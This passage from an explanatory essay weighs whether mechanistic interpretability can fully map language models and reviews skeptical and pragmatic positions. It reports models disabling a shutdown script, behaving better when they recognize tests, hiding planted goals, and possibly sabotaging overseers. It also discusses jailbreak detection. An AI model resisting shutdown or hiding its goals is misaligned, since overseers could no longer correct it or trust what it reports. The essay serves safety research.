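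*Mech interp lacks good paradigms* takes a less favourable view of the field's concepts. It gives the example of a quantity that rises both with temperature and when two gases mix, which researchers without the concept of entropy might call polysemantic. The essay also recalls a thought experiment in which neuroscientists disable parts of a microprocessor to study it, and fail to discover how it is organized.

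Engineers have a complete map of a microprocessor, however, because they designed it. The thought experiment therefore shows that a map can exist even when the usual experiments fail to find it. The networks that multiply modulo a prime are a real example, since their solution looked very complicated until researchers ordered the numbers by exponent. Nobody knows whether suitable concepts exist for a language model.

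In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire is confident that people can engineer understandable AI systems at the frontier, and asks only whether they will do so before superintelligent models are widely used. Its *Intentional Design* explains how the company wants to use that understanding. Researchers would divide a model into meaningful parts, use them to predict what the model would learn from each piece of training data, and intervene if it was about to learn the wrong thing. Goodfire's business depends on these aims, and its statement of them is not yet evidence that they are achievable.

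### Anthropic's target for 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave dates for the optimistic view in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He announced the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years it would be a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI, like an MRI scan. He worried that this might be too late, because he thought extremely powerful systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

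Amodei based his confidence more on recent progress than on how much researchers already understood. He wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Thirty million would be about 3% of a billion, or about 1% after excluding the dead latents. He also expected a model to have millions of circuits, and researchers had traced a small number of them by hand.

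The essay uses two standards. Amodei writes of an MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, which would be close to a complete map. But the scan he wants in practice only has to have a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. The 2027 goal uses this weaker standard, which a tool could meet while leaving most of the network unexplained.

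There is little sign that the goal is close. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that methods for explaining how models work internally had lagged behind the models' capabilities. They warned that the gap could widen as models grow and that deceptive behaviour might go undetected. Amodei did not specify which problems count or how often a tool has to find them, so people may disagree about whether Anthropic has met the target even after the date has passed.

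### Whether a large network has a short explanation

A month after Amodei's essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, advised planning on the assumption that mechanistic interpretability will not succeed. Their premise is that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists usually understand such systems through large-scale patterns, as when meteorologists predict the weather without tracking every molecule.

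Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an advanced model is too large to capture in an explanation that a person can keep in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, whereas such an explanation might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. They add that compression loses edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. These are often the cases in which a model is dangerous.

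This is a good argument against a one-paragraph explanation, but a useful map could be much longer. Programmers work on software too large for anyone to remember by looking up the part they need. Whether that would work for a network depends on how far its parts can be understood separately. An explanation can also be much shorter than a network's weights, as it is for the network that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. The argument is much stronger for memorized facts, because if they follow no pattern, no description of them can be much shorter than the facts themselves.

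Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens those patterns. They report that the method has made models more honest and more resistant to attack. But their objection about edge cases applies to it too, because a few large-scale patterns leave out more exceptions than a detailed map would.

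They also point to problems with earlier methods and findings. In a 2020 study, researchers set some of an image classifier's layers to random values and found that its saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determine the classifier's decision, barely changed. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning, but it responded to different kinds of sentences in another dataset. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that perform one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

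Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent". Chris Potts rejects this kind of claim in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He points out that in 2013 two researchers used a new interpretability method to find a record-setting image classifier, and that the discovery of induction heads, which copy earlier text, led to better model architectures. These examples show that partial understanding can be useful, but they do not make a complete map more likely.

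Another objection is that there is no mechanism left to find, because engineers wrote the code that runs the network and can read every weight. That is true of the arithmetic, but *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that safety requires understanding functional organization, meaning how the parts of a trained system work together. Reading the weights was not enough to reveal this in the Clock and Pizza networks, where researchers had to do experiments to tell the two algorithms apart.

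### Why Google DeepMind changed its priorities

The Google DeepMind team had itself pursued complete reverse engineering. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported testing whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B.

The researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts, some of which included jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's restrictions), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with unfamiliar jailbreaks. A linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones, so they expected a classifier that used only a few meaningful latents to avoid the accidental patterns and do better on unfamiliar prompts.

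The linear probe was nearly perfect on both the training data and the unfamiliar prompts, while no single autoencoder latent could fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 latents could fit the training data but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as one basic concept. In that case the probe combines many concepts, and the dictionary could be correct without having a latent for harmful intent. But this would not explain why a linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. The dictionary had therefore lost information that mattered for safety, so a map based on it would have been incomplete.

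The autoencoders did help the team notice accidental differences between its sets of harmful and harmless prompts, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could do this about as well. Smith and colleagues did not think their own experiment alone justified a change of direction. They gave autoencoder research a lower priority because other groups had also reported negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models.

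In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists the obstacles, which include superposition across layers, self-repair, and reconstruction errors that show no sign of disappearing. Models now also use tools and work through many steps, with random choices along the way, which makes the computation more complicated than predicting a single token. The team believes that networks have some clear structure that drives their most important behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also improve performance. Researchers have made progress in understanding the clear structure, but little in understanding the rules of thumb.

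The team considers ambitious research one bet among several, and argues that most additional researchers would achieve more by working on tasks with measurable results. It does not claim that a complete map is impossible, but Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in an interview about the race to read AI minds that he saw no realistic prospect of understanding enough to provide the robust guarantees that some people want.

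The dispute is partly about how to measure success. Google DeepMind wants to judge ambitious research by its results on practical tasks, whereas Gao wants to judge it by how faithfully it describes the network. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that practical tests favour whatever beats simpler methods, even if it produces no understanding. A project could make years of progress towards a complete map and still fail such tests. Google DeepMind's proposal partly allows for this, because some tasks can test understanding, such as asking researchers to find a hidden goal that a model has been given.

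### What partial readings deliver

Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

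The researchers could find the problem without knowing how the model recognizes a test or decides what to do next, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the direction might have contained some concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused part of the change, though the team doubts that it did. A more detailed map could help determine whether this happened.

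Some questions about a model's behaviour can be answered without looking inside it. Google DeepMind studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown had priority, it always complied. Other researchers later found that some OpenAI models occasionally resisted shutdown even when given this instruction, so the explanation does not cover every model.

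Researchers have also tried to translate activations directly into sentences. In a natural language autoencoder, a network called the verbalizer writes a description of the activations, which has to contain enough information to rebuild them. These descriptions are much easier to read than a list of latents, but *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that one can't trace which part of the activations led to a particular statement, and that the verbalizer can invent thoughts the model did not have.

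A verbalizer's description of a model's activations could be false even if a second network can accurately rebuild the activations from it. If the verbalizer always wrote "garden" when the model was processing a date, the second network could learn to treat the word as a date and still rebuild the activations well. To check a description, researchers would have to change the activations it refers to and see whether the model's behaviour changed as the description implies. Even a correct description covers one set of activations and leaves out the weights that produced them.

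### Handing the work to AI agents

The amount of work is one of the main obstacles to a complete map. If a model has a billion concepts, a person checking one per minute without a break would need about 1,900 years. Supporters of the ambitious approach therefore expect AI systems to do much of the work. Models already name latents, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic was working on automating the search for circuits. Google DeepMind lists investigations that agents can carry out as one of the field's achievements.

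In 2026, AI agents wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested, and a language model described individual weights in the July study of weight-sparse transformers. These systems did well-defined parts of the work at a scale people could not match. Researchers still designed the tests and chose what to describe, and neither study showed how a whole model computes its answers.

People don't have to trust an agent's description if they can test it against the network. For example, they can test whether a neuron responds to the Titanic by measuring its activity on new text. Interpretations such as "this circuit plans to deceive the user" are harder to test, because someone has to decide what counts as deception. If another model makes that decision, it could make the same mistake as the agent.

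In a comment on Gao's essay, a reader asks who would understand the finished map. The reader considers full understanding unattainable if it means that a person can answer any question about a model without relying on another system, because the model contains more detail than a person can hold. If the person may rely on another system to read the map, the map could be complete and usable, but the person would have to trust that system.

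Researchers might build that trust in stages. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that if they can be fairly confident an early system isn't sabotaging them, they might be more confident in the next one. He was not sure this would work. Each system would have to be reliable enough to examine a more capable successor, and a mistake at one stage could carry over to the next.

### Showing that something is absent

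A map with poor coverage can still show that a model contains a harmful mechanism, because one clear example is enough. Likewise, a probe can be a useful alarm if it catches many harmful requests, and explaining one failure requires identifying only the causes that contributed to it. But to show that a model contains no harmful mechanism, researchers have to account for every place where one could be.

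The reader who doubted that full understanding is attainable extended that doubt to single questions. Someone who consults only the part of a map that bears on a question can't be certain of the answer without knowing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it. The same difficulty affects Amodei's hope of systematically blocking all jailbreaks, which would require knowing every way a prompt can get around the model's restrictions.

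A map with high average coverage can still miss a harmful mechanism, because such a mechanism can be small. For example, rewriting just one of VPD's 9,972 components changed how a model responded to emoticons. A map that explained 99.9% of those components would still leave about ten unexplained, any of which could matter.

The map must also cover unusual inputs. A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay asked whether researchers might explain a network separately on many small sets of inputs without ever finding one explanation that holds for all of them. Those explanations together could still show that a mechanism is absent if the sets covered every input the network might receive. But attackers often choose inputs that nobody thought to include, such as the scrambled request that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused for reasons its attribution graph could not show.

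Developers can conclude that something is probably absent from a model without having a complete map. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that their model has a hidden goal. Their tools find nine out of ten hidden goals that colleagues have planted in other models, and never raise false alarms. If the tools find nothing in this model, the chance falls to about 1.1%. This calculation assumes that real hidden goals are as easy to find as planted ones. Google DeepMind points out that in one exercise with a planted goal, the researchers looking for it received data that included obviously suspicious training documents, so some of them could find the goal by doing little more than searching the text.

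Alternatively, researchers could leave some parts unexplained if they could prove that those parts never change the output by more than a small amount. VPD does not yet guarantee this, as its adversarial tests showed. Developers could also remove the unexplained parts, but this would make the model less capable, as happened when Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the components that seemed to matter.
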